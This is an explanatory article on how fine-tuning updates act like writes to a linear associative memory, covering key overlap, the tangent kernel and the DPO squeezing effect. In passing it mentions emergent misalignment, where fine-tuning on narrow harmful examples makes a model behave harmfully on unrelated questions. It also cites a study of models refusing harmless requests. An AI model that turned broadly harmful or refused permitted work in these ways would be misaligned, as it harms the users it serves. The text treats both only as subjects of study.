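# Fine-tuning as editing an associative memory, and what this predicts about generalization

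## Background: fine-tuning and linear associative memory

Fine-tuning means training a language model further, after its main training, on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a new skill, style or body of facts. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes it as adapting some or all of a pretrained model's parameters to new data. As a side effect, training on one set of inputs also changes what the model does on others, and it is hard to predict which ones.

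One way to think about those side effects is to treat a layer of the model as a linear associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors and returns the second of a pair when multiplied by the first. In this view, training on an example adds an entry to the matrix. The entry is as large as the model's error on that example, and it changes the layer's output for other inputs in proportion to their similarity to the example. Rival accounts explain the side effects by the gradients of the whole network, or by a single shift that fine-tuning adds to every input. Comparing these accounts requires some knowledge of how a model turns text into a prediction, how training changes the model, and how a matrix can store information.

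### How a language model predicts and learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model is usually a transformer, which replaces each token with a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and then passes this hidden vector through a stack of layers. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe the stack as alternating attention and feed-forward blocks, each of which adds its output to its input.

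Attention moves information between positions in the text. At the end of "The capital of France is", an attention block compares the current hidden vector with those at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses these to average vectors computed from those positions. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both kinds of block rely heavily on multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights, which is the operation the memory account describes.

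After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

p(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

A token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable.

Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token: zero if the model was certain and right, and larger the less probable it made the correct token. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight, and a gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

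W ← W − η ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on new data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, whereas a low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains only an added term ΔW = BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows.

### Surprise, residual and spillover

Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions. One training example pairs the question "What time do you open on Sunday?" with the answer "ten". Before training, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "nine" and 0.02 to "ten", and spreads the rest over other tokens.

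The surprise of a training token is the model's cross-entropy loss on that token before the update. It equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token, and is measured in nats. For "ten" it is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9 nats. If the model had given "ten" a probability of 0.9, the surprise would have been about 0.1 nats.

The residual is the target output minus the model's current output. Here the target is a probability of 1 for "ten" and 0 for everything else, so the residual is +0.98 on "ten", −0.60 on "nine", and slightly negative on the other tokens. A gradient step starts from these numbers and works backwards through the network. Inner layers have residuals too, but the training data contain no targets for them, so we use the gradient instead.

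Surprise and the residual rise together, but they are not interchangeable. If the probability of "ten" had been 0.0002 instead of 0.02, surprise would have more than doubled, to 8.5 nats, while the residual on "ten" would have risen only from 0.98 to 0.9998.

Spillover is a change in behaviour on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. After training, the shop's model might also say that the public library opens at ten, although the training examples never mentioned the library. If the change had instead affected the answer to "When can I come in on Sunday?", the shop would have called it generalization. The gradient step is computed the same way in either case, so the distinction depends on what the shop wanted.

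### A memory made of outer products

Linear associative memory is much older than language models. Kohonen (1972) proposed it in *Correlation Matrix Memories* as an engineering model of storage and recall. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) derived the same rule from neurophysiology by assuming that a connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities.

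Each item consists of a key k, which serves as its address, and a value v, which the memory should return for that key. (Attention blocks have keys and values of their own. In what follows, a key is the vector entering a layer, and its value is the vector the layer should return for it.) To store the pair, one forms the outer product vkᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. To store many pairs, one adds their outer products together:

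W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Reading takes a single multiplication. Presenting the key kⱼ gives

Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ·kⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)

If every key has length one, the first term is exactly the wanted value. Kohonen calls the rest crosstalk. It is the sum of the other stored values, each multiplied by its key overlap, the inner product of its key with the presented key. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes the same equation in terms of similarity. The memory returns a combination of all its stored values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the presented key.

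Two short keys are enough to see the effect. Take k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1), which are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero, and give them the values v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). Presenting k₁ returns (1, 0), which is v₁ with nothing added. Now replace the second key with k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). It still has length one, but its overlap with k₁ is 0.6. The stored matrix becomes

W = [1, 0; 0.6, 0.8]

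with a semicolon between the rows, and presenting k₁ returns (1, 0.6). That is the right value plus six tenths of the wrong one. Presenting k₂ returns (0.6, 1), with the same contamination in the other direction.

Some of this error comes from the write rule. Because the two overlapping keys point in different directions, a different matrix, [1, −0.75; 0, 1.25], returns both values exactly. The delta rule, which writes only the difference between the correct value and the memory's current output, approaches that matrix when repeated over the two pairs. But no write rule protects keys that were not stored. Adding any term vkᵀ to the matrix changes the output at another key k′ by v(k·k′), so a single write changes the output at every key that is not orthogonal to k.

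Kohonen regarded this reach as an advantage. In a simulation with patterns on a grid of 140 elements and 4,000 randomly wired memory elements, a key that resembled a stored pattern retrieved most of that pattern. The memory is associative because a partial or altered cue still retrieves its item. The same property may explain spillover. If the key for the library question is close to the key for the shop question, storing "ten" under one key partly stores it under the other.

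### How much a linear memory can hold

Plain outer-product storage recalls values without interference only when the keys are mutually orthogonal, and a space of d dimensions has room for at most d such keys. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that attention without its softmax, which is mathematically an outer-product memory, therefore makes retrieval errors when it stores more than d associations. A better write rule cannot guarantee exact recall beyond that limit, because the matrix's outputs for d linearly independent keys determine its output for every other key.

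A language model can recall a fact without exact retrieval, as long as the right token gets the highest score. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with countries and capitals. The matrix takes in the vector for France, and the output counts as correct if it matches the vector for Paris better than that of any other capital. Crosstalk causes an error only when it lifts a competitor above the right answer. Exact recall would limit a layer with hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers to about 4,096 items, which seems far too few for what language models can recall. The looser criterion raises the limit from d items to roughly d², the number of weights in the matrix, up to logarithmic factors.

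Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for n pairs of random Gaussian vectors:

d² = 2 n ln n

As the memory grows, the probability that some matrix ranks all n correct answers first approaches one if d² exceeds this value by a fixed proportion, and zero if it falls short by a fixed proportion. The logarithm comes from the number of wrong answers. Under outer-product storage, each wrong answer gets a score from crosstalk, typically of size √n/d, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times bigger. The limit is roughly where that largest score equals the right answer's score of about 1.

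For d = 4,096, the formula gives about 630,000 pairs. Plain outer-product storage holds fewer, since Barnfield and colleagues' guarantee for it requires d² to exceed 8 n ln n, which allows about 170,000 pairs. Both formulas describe the limit of very large d, so they give only order-of-magnitude estimates at any real size.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the same threshold with methods from statistical physics and also studied how the best matrix reaches it. Outer-product storage gives correct answers high scores on average, but those scores vary widely. The best matrix raises each correct score to just above the highest competing score. They also calculated the capacity of matrices built as a product of two thinner ones, the same form as a low-rank adapter. A matrix with a quarter of the full rank holds roughly three fifths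 as many pairs as an unrestricted one. This counts against the idea that a low-rank change must be crude, but it is only suggestive for fine-tuning because adapters usually have a much lower rank.

All these figures assume random keys, and random keys barely overlap. Two random vectors of length one in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/64, positive or negative, so a write at one moves the output at the other by under two per cent. The keys that a model computes from related sentences probably lie much closer together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, worked out what closeness costs. They studied outer-product storage in which each key first passes through R random nonlinear features, and measured recall by the cosine between the returned vector and the wanted one, where 1 means the same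 direction. For N stored items with unrelated values, recall of item i is approximately

1 / √(1 + (N − 1)/R + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Kᵢⱼ²)

where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of keys i and j. The term (N − 1)/R is noise, and it shrinks as the memory gets wider. The sum over similarities does not depend on R at all. An item with ten stored neighbours at similarity 0.5 has a recall of at most 0.53, however wide the memory. Zhang and colleagues tested their predictions on representations of photographs and medical scans, and the measured curves followed them closely. They have no comparable test on language models.

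Their formula assumes that the values are unrelated, so it leaves out cases where spillover helps. When neighbouring keys have similar values, crosstalk pushes recall towards the right answer. For example, overlap between the keys for two phrasings of the question about the shop's hours is useful, because both should get the same answer. But the keys for the shop and the library may overlap just as much, even though questions about their hours should get different answers.

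For fine-tuning, the total capacity of a layer matters less than how adding an entry affects those already stored. Two questions remain to be tested on real models. The first is whether the size of the update an example causes tracks its surprise. The second is whether treating a layer as an associative memory, with key overlap as the measure of similarity, predicts spillover. Spillover ranges from a wrong opening hour at the library to emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

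## The view that fine-tuning writes errors into a memory

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent. When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, a gradient step on that matrix adds an outer product to it, with the layer's input as the key and the error as the value. The memory view rests on this fact. If this view captures most of what matters in fine-tuning, we can calculate spillover from residuals and key overlaps alone.

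### The delta rule as a gradient step

Take a single matrix W that should return the value v for the key k, and measure its error by half the squared distance between the wanted output and the actual one:

E(W) = ½‖v − Wk‖²

The weight in row a and column b affects only the a-th number of the output, in proportion to the b-th number of the key. The derivative of E with respect to that weight is therefore minus the a-th number of v − Wk times the b-th number of k. Collecting these derivatives for all the weights gives the matrix −(v − Wk)kᵀ, and a gradient step with learning rate β subtracts β times this matrix:

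W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The term in brackets is the residual. The change is a rank-one update, meaning the outer product of two vectors.

Plain outer-product storage adds vkᵀ instead, regardless of what the memory already returns. Irie and Gershman illustrate the difference by presenting the same pair twice. With a key of length one and an initially empty memory, plain storage returns v after the first write and 2v after the second. Under the delta rule with β = 1, the residual is zero the second time, so the matrix doesn't change. Plain storage is also a gradient step, on the loss −vᵀWk. Moving the output further along v always lowers this loss, so it has no minimum at which the updates would stop.

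To find the effect of a delta-rule write on any other key q, multiply the change in W by q:

change in output at q = β(v − Wk)(k·q)

This is the residual times the key overlap, scaled by the learning rate β. At k itself, the overlap is the key's squared length, so for a key of length one, the write removes a fraction β of the error.

For example, suppose a memory with a single output has the matrix W = [2, −0.25], which returns 2 at k₁ = (1, 0) and 1 at k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Writing 5 at k₁ with β = 1 corrects a residual of 3 and changes the matrix to [5, −0.25]. The output at k₁ rises by 3, as intended, but the output at k₂ also rises by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, even though the update did not train on k₂.

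| Key | Overlap with k₁ | Output before | After the delta rule | After plain storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 2.8 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Plain storage adds the whole 5 to the 2 already there, so it overshoots at k₁ and changes the outputs for overlapping keys more. Under both rules, the output for a key orthogonal to k₁ stays the same, and the output for a key with negative overlap moves in the opposite direction.

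Writing the old value at k₂ again restores it, but this write has a residual of −1.8 and lowers the output at k₁ from 5 to 3.92. Each round of alternating between the two pairs multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, the square of the overlap, so the matrix approaches one that returns both values. The damage at k₂ came from training on k₁ alone. Fine-tuning usually has the same problem, because its data contain the new examples and few or none of the old ones.

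Not every learning rule causes spillover this wide. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) notes that under both plain storage and the delta rule, interference depends only on how much the keys overlap. The paper introduces a rule that corrects only the strength of the link between one key and one value, which leaves another stored link unchanged if either the two links' keys or their values are orthogonal. That rule is used for short-term memory inside a new kind of model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses gradient descent on the loss and so has the wider spillover.

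### Every error stays in the sum

Fine-tuning makes many writes, and they simply add up. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, stated the result for any linear layer that gradient descent has trained, including one deep inside a larger network. Its final weights are its starting weights W₀ plus one outer product for every input that reached it during training:

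W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

Multiplying by a new input x gives the layer's output:

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ·x)

Here xₜ is the t-th training input to the layer. The error signal eₜ is minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that step. For the squared error above, it is β(v − Wk). The second equation, the dual form, is exactly equivalent to the first. It describes the layer as a store of every training input paired with its error signal. For a new input, the layer adds up the stored errors, each weighted by key overlap. Irie and colleagues trace the mathematics to 1964 work on perceptrons by Aizerman and colleagues.

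For fine-tuning, W₀ is the pretrained layer, and the sum contains every change that fine-tuning made to it. Three passes over a thousand examples of 200 tokens each add 600,000 entries to the sum in every layer. A later entry can cancel the effect of an earlier one on some inputs, but every entry stays in the sum. If a new input is orthogonal to every stored input, the layer's output for it is exactly the same as before fine-tuning.

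The memory's entries are errors, so an example the model already handles perfectly adds nothing to it. Gershman and colleagues describe linear layers as memorizing "their experienced error patterns". This differs from simply remembering the training data. Two models fine-tuned on the same questions and answers can end up with different memories because they got different things wrong.

Irie and colleagues also examined the store directly in a small network with two hidden layers of 800 units. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits and recorded all 384,000 inputs that reached each layer. For each test image, they added up its overlaps with the stored inputs, separately for each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the largest total matched the network's answer on 85 per cent of the images it classified correctly. On the images it got wrong, the digit with the largest total was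 the network's wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the true digit only 21 per cent of the time. Overlap with past inputs therefore gives some indication of the network's mistakes as well as its successes.

This is weaker support for the memory view than it may seem. The totals leave out the error signals, and any network whose layers place similar images close together would probably do well on the same test. When Irie and colleagues weighted each overlap by the length of its error signal, they found no consistent trend, presumably because length doesn't capture the error's direction. So the experiment supports the overlap half of "residual times overlap" but provides no evidence about the residual half.

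Their language experiment was even smaller. They trained a one-layer recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on Wikipedia text and gave it a sentence about an ironclad warship. The largest overlaps were with passages about other warships that had a similar sentence structure. A similarly structured sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among the top matches. If keys in large models also combine subject and sentence form, training a model on an answer about one shop's hours should affect its answers about other opening hours more than its answers to questions that share only the words "What time".

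### Where the error comes from in a deep network

Layers in the middle of a transformer have no targets of their own, only the gradient that backpropagation delivers to them. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, treat that gradient as the thing to store. For a network in which each layer multiplies by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function, the update to layer ℓ is

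W_ℓ ← W_ℓ − η δ_ℓ xᵀ

where x is the layer's input and δ_ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output before the nonlinear function. Backpropagation computes δ_ℓ from the layer above. It multiplies that layer's own δ by the transpose of its weight matrix, then scales each number by the slope of the nonlinear function. Behrouz and colleagues call δ_ℓ the "local output surprise" of the layer, and they describe training by backpropagation as building an associative memory that maps each input to the error in its prediction.

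Their surprise is a vector giving the direction in which the layer's output should have been different. It is the residual with its sign reversed. Surprise in nats is a single number, the same for every layer. A token can have a high surprise in nats and still produce a small δ in a layer whose output had little influence on the prediction.

We can recover the delta rule in a middle layer by inventing a target v equal to the layer's current output minus δ_ℓ, which makes the residual v − Wx exactly −δ_ℓ. But this target changes at every step because it depends on the weights of this layer and all the layers above it. Behrouz and colleagues warn against the common misreading of backpropagation as plain outer-product storage, in which the values exist before they are written. In backpropagation, the memory's current state helps produce the values written to it, so what a training example writes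 depends on what earlier examples have written.

### The write for next-token prediction

Language models train on cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, so the residual has to be worked out again. Suppose the trained matrix W is the last one before the model scores its vocabulary. Each token t has an output vector uₜ, and its logit for an input with key k is

zₜ = uₜᵀWk

Let a be the correct next token and pₜ the softmax probability of token t. The loss is −ln pₐ, which equals −zₐ + ln Σₜ exp(zₜ). The derivative of zₜ with respect to W is uₜkᵀ. The derivative of the logarithm is the average of these matrices over the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities. A gradient step with learning rate η then makes the change

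ΔW = η(uₐ − ū)kᵀ

where ū = Σₜ pₜuₜ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) gives this derivation for a memory with one input vector and one output vector per fact. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) contains an earlier form of the result, namely that gradient descent on cross-entropy builds a weighted sum of outer products of input and output vectors.

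The bracket again holds a target minus a current output. The target is the output vector of the correct token, and the current output is the blend of tokens that the model expected. Separating the correct token from the rest makes the size of the write easier to see:

uₐ − ū = (1 − pₐ)(uₐ − m)

Here m is the average output vector of all the other tokens, weighted by their relative probabilities. The factor 1 − pₐ shrinks as the model gives the right answer more probability, but it never reaches zero, so repeated passes over the same example keep adding smaller and smaller entries. The factor also can't exceed one, so the residual levels off as surprise grows.

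The effect on any token s at any key q follows by multiplication:

change in zₛ at q = η [uₛ·(uₐ − ū)] (k·q)

The shop in the earlier example fine-tunes a model to answer "ten" where it had given "nine" a probability of 0.60 and "ten" 0.02. We assume for simplicity that the output vectors are orthogonal and of length one, that the key has length one, and that η = 1. The write raises the logit of "ten" by 0.98 and lowers that of "nine" by 0.60, so "nine" goes from 30 times as probable as "ten" to about 6 times. If the question about the library started with the same preferences and its key overlaps the shop's by 0.6, the gap between its logits narrows by 0.95 instead of 1.58, and "nine" goes from 30 times as probable as "ten" to about 12 times.

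So this one write shifts the probabilities a good deal but does not change the answer for the library. The answer would have changed if "nine" had started out less than about 2.6 times as probable as "ten". Anyone who looks only at a model's top answer will see no spillover for a while and then a sudden flip, even if the logits moved smoothly.

Real output vectors are not orthogonal. If the vectors for "nine" and "ten" had an inner product of 0.5, the same write would narrow the gap by only half as much, so closing it would take more writes. A token whose output vector resembles that of "ten" also gets part of the increase, so training on "ten" might raise "eleven" a little.

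Over a whole dataset, writes can reinforce one another or cancel. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out a simple case in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They gave each fact a key with two components, one shared by all facts and one nearly random and specific to that fact, so any two keys overlap by about the same amount, α. When the model trains on n new facts at once, each old fact's hidden vector moves by a sum of the new facts' errors, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the old fact's key, as in the dual form. Because every overlap is close to α, that sum reduces to α times the average error.

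The average error matters because the part of the error specific to one new fact reaches that fact's own hidden vector with a weight of only 1/n, whereas the part common to all the new facts reaches every fact, old and new, with a weight of α. With a thousand new facts and an α of 0.1, the weights are 0.001 and 0.1. If the new answers all pull in one direction, the outputs for inputs that have little else in common with the training data will shift that way first, and quickly. If the answers pull in different directions, the common part largely cancels. Narrow examples can therefore produce a broad change, provided that the keys share a component and the errors agree, which answers the obvious objection that writes at particular addresses could only have local effects.

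### What is exact and what is assumed

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is exactly an outer product of an error signal and the matrix's input for one token position, and a sum of such products for a batch of text. This holds in both attention and feed-forward blocks. Some layers also add a bias, a trainable vector that does not depend on the input. A bias behaves like a memory whose key is always 1, so any change training makes to it applies in full to every input.

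Low-rank adapters also write errors into a memory, but the overlap between inputs is measured differently. An adapter adds a term BA to the weight matrix, and B usually starts at zero. While A stays fixed, a gradient step on B is an outer product of the error signal and Ax, so how much training on x changes the output for q depends on (Ax)·(Aq) instead of x·q. Two inputs with little overlap in the full matrix may overlap heavily after A reduces them from thousands of numbers to a few dozen.

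The identities are exact, but they also hold for an image classifier and for a network with random weights that has learned nothing, so they cannot be evidence that language models store facts as pairs of keys and values. They only divide each layer's change among the training examples, given a complete record of the fine-tuning run. A forecast made before the run lacks that record, so it needs assumptions.

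The first is that keys stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the earlier layers too, so an input that reached a layer as q before training may reach it as q′ afterwards. The change in the layer's output is then

W₀(q′ − q) + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ·q′)

and the first term has nothing to do with any write in this layer. A forecast based on the old keys leaves that term out and uses slightly wrong overlaps in the other. The error is probably small for a short run at a low learning rate, and there is no general reason for it to stay small in a long one.

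The forecast also considers one layer at a time. The softmax formula applies to a matrix that feeds directly into the logits, but fine-tuning usually changes dozens of matrices, and the effect of a write in an early layer passes through all the layers above it. One complication is normalization, which repeatedly rescales a transformer's hidden vectors to a standard size. When a write adds a large common component to a vector, the rescaling shrinks the rest of it. In the model of Palit and colleagues, this rescaling allows old answers hidden by fine-tuning to come back later in the same run. Multiplying residual by overlap in a single linear layer would not predict this.

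A forecast uses the pretrained model's errors, whereas training uses the errors that remain when it reaches each example. Large steps and long runs both make this mismatch worse. In the worked example above, suppose the next training pair has a target of 2.8 at k₂. Its residual was 1.8 before training, but the write at k₁ has already moved the output at k₂ to 2.8, so the second pair writes nothing.

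The memory view also assumes that training uses plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses other optimizers. Momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. This is largely compatible with the memory view, because it spreads each write over later steps. Behrouz and colleagues calculate that at a common setting, the latest 43 gradients make up 99 per cent of the average. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the change to the weights is generally no longer an outer product with the layer's input.

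Muon, a newer optimizer, is even harder to reconcile with the view. It keeps the directions in a matrix's update but sets all their strengths to one. In the associative-memory model of *When and How does Muon Precondition?*, this operation applies directly to the matrix of errors. For a single example, Muon therefore makes the write η(uₐ − ū)kᵀ the same size whether the model was badly wrong or almost right. Real batches mix many examples, which weakens the effect, but the choice of optimizer could still determine whether the size of an update depends on the error.

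### What the view predicts

If the assumptions hold well enough, an experimenter can forecast the effects of a fine-tuning run cheaply. A single pass of the pretrained model over the training data, without any training, supplies the keys and the probabilities. The forecasts that matter are these:

1. **Layers accept single writes.** A rank-one update at a chosen key should install a chosen answer and leave inputs with orthogonal keys alone. Knowledge editing with ROME, a method that computes such an update directly, depends on this being roughly true.

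2. **The size of an update follows the residual.** Tokens that the model already predicts with confidence should barely change the weights. Among tokens that it considers very unlikely, further surprise should make little difference.

3. **Spillover follows key overlap.** Across inputs that the training data never mention, changes in logits should be proportional to overlap with the training keys, once each key is weighted by its residual. They should vanish where the overlap is zero and reverse where it is negative. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rely on this prediction to explain why learning new facts damages some old answers and spares others.

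4. **The new mistakes resemble the training answers.** A model that has learned that the shop opens at ten should start to say "ten" about the library, and not some arbitrary hour. Answers that the model held by a narrow margin should go first.

5. **Broad changes need shared keys and errors that agree.** A narrow set of harmful examples should make a model misbehave on unrelated questions only if the keys of those questions overlap with the training keys, and only if the training errors push in a common direction. Finding broad misbehaviour where the overlap is close to zero in every trained layer would count heavily against the view.

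## The view that spillover depends on the gradients of the whole network

Key overlap compares two inputs as they enter one layer, but fine-tuning usually changes many layers at once. Under a rival view, similarity is therefore measured over every weight in the network.

Consider a model with a single output f, and let ∇f(x) be the gradient of that output, instead of the loss, over all the weights at input x. Training on an input xᵤ with squared error moves the weights along the gradient at xᵤ, by the learning rate η times the residual. For a small step, the output at another input xₒ changes by approximately

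η × residual × ∇f(xₒ)·∇f(xᵤ)

This is the delta rule's formula with gradients in place of keys. The inner product of the two gradients is the tangent kernel. It is large when the outputs for both inputs depend strongly on the same weights, in the same direction. Jacot and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for infinitely wide networks, where it stays constant throughout training, but it isn't guaranteed to stay constant in a real language model.

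### The decomposition into A, K and G

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended this formula to models that output probabilities. Suppose a model takes one gradient step on an input xᵤ whose correct next token is y. The log-probabilities at another input xₒ then change by

Δ log π(· | xₒ) ≈ −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ, y)

Here π stands for the model's probabilities. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the left side is a list of V changes, G is a list of V numbers, and A and K are V-by-V matrices. Ren (2025) derives the formula from the chain rule in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

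**G** is p − e_y at the training input, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. This is the residual with its sign reversed, and the minus sign in the formula restores the original sign.

**K** is the tangent kernel, which converts a push on the logits at the training input into a change in the logits at the other input. Its entry in row s and column t is the inner product, over all the weights, of the gradient of logit s at xₒ and the gradient of logit t at xᵤ.

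**A** equals I − 1pᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and p is now the vector of probabilities at xₒ. It turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting from each change the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore leaves the log-probabilities unchanged.

In the earlier example, a shop trained its model to answer "ten" where "nine" had been more probable, and the model started with the same probabilities for the question about the library. Suppose K passes on 0.6 of the push on each logit. With η = 1, the library's logit for "ten" rises by 0.59 and its logit for "nine" falls by 0.36. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens, the weighted average change is about −0.20. Subtracting this average gives log-probability changes of about +0.79 for "ten", −0.16 for "nine"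 and +0.20 for another hour such as "eleven". So "eleven" becomes more probable, although its logit hardly changes, because "nine" becomes less probable.

The formula leaves out terms of order η², so it describes a single small step. For a longer answer, the effects of the tokens add up. The full calculation is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives K ten billion entries for every pair of token positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each answer.

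### Key overlap is one factor in the kernel

Suppose fine-tuning changes only the final matrix W, so that the logits are z = Wh, where h is the vector entering the matrix. Each logit depends on its own row of W, and its gradient with respect to that row is h. Two different logits share no weights, so the inner product of their gradients is zero. For the same logit at two inputs, it is hₒ·hᵤ. The kernel is therefore

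K(xₒ, xᵤ) = (hₒ·hᵤ) I

and the decomposition becomes

Δ log π(· | xₒ) ≈ η (hₒ·hᵤ) A(xₒ) (e_y − p(xᵤ))

This is the memory view's residual times key overlap, followed by the softmax correction.

For a matrix deeper in the network, the gradient of logit s is an outer product bₛkᵀ. Here k is the key entering the matrix, and bₛ is the vector that backpropagation delivers to the matrix's output when it starts from logit s. The inner product of two outer products is the product of two inner products, so at a pair of token positions the matrix contributes

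(bₛ(xₒ)·bₜ(xᵤ)) × (k(xₒ)·k(xᵤ))

to the entry of K in row s and column t. The whole kernel is the sum of these contributions over all trained matrices and pairs of positions.

Key overlap is only one of two factors. The other measures whether changing the layer's output would affect the two answers in the same way. Two questions with similar keys may not interact if later layers use that layer's output differently for each. If the second factor is negative, the effect would be reversed. If the keys are orthogonal in every trained matrix and at every position, the kernel is zero whatever the second factor is, leaving aside biases.

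The two views therefore agree on where a small training step cannot cause spillover, but differ on how well key overlap alone can predict its size elsewhere. Key overlap alone predicts the size well only if the second factor varies little across inputs, or at least less than the keys do.

### How answers changed during fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland tested their framework on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and on two small Qwen1.5 models. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 prompts from a collection of human-rated answers and tracked the probability of 14 kinds of response for 500 of these prompts.

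The answers in the training data became steadily more probable. Rephrasings of them became more probable at first and then less, while scrambled versions became less probable from the start. Ren attributes this to two opposing effects. A rephrasing's similarity to the training answer raises its probability, but probabilities must sum to one, so the training answer's gain lowers the probability of everything else. As the model learns the answer, G shrinks, the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it. This explanation is incomplete, because G also drives the second effect, so both should weaken together.

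When the model had trained on questions 1 and 2, it also became more likely to answer question 1 with the answer to question 2, and this probability kept rising throughout training. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may cause one kind of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase or fact from a different context. The result fits the memory view's prediction that new mistakes resemble the training answers.

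These experiments don't show whether the tangent kernel measures similarity better than key overlap does, because Ren inferred the similarity of responses from their wording and meaning, and key overlap might well have put them in the same order. Ren reports direct measurements of the kernel only for a classifier of handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 made it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4 but had almost no effect on how it classified a 0. After about 30 disorderly passes through the data, the kernel's size still changed a good deal, but the ranking of which digits affected which stayed fairly stable. Ren's analysis relies on that stable ranking and doesn't require a constant kernel.

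### The squeezing effect

Ordinary fine-tuning only makes chosen answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Ren and Sutherland found that lowering the probability of an already improbable answer can shift probability between other answers. They call this the squeezing effect.

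Reversing the sign of the update lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability. The table shows one such step against "noon", with η = 1 and a key of length one.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 0.600 | +0.600 | 0.689 |
| eight | 0.250 | +0.250 | 0.202 |
| ten | 0.149 | +0.149 | 0.109 |
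| noon | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.0002 |

The rejected token, "noon", had a probability of only 0.001, so nearly all of the 0.089 that "nine" gained came from "eight" and "ten". In this setting, the rejected token always loses probability and the most probable remaining token always gains some. This effect tends to be stronger when the model's predictions are more concentrated or the rejected token is less probable.

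This may explain why long DPO runs can make even the preferred answers less probable. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the lost probability went to the sequence formed by taking the model's top token at each position. The probability of scrambled answers, which appeared in neither half of the training pairs, fell much faster under DPO than under ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

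They also tried to remedy this by first training the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. With ChatGPT as judge, this model won 47 per cent of comparisons with a conventionally trained one before DPO, and 69 per cent after four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent.

The one-step explanation has a difficulty, because the squeezing cancels exactly if training raises one token and lowers another by equal steps in the same context. Ren accepts this but points out that the contexts differ once the two answers diverge, and reproduces the effect with paired updates in a toy model with 16 tokens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers whose gradients can stay large even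 when the loss is small.

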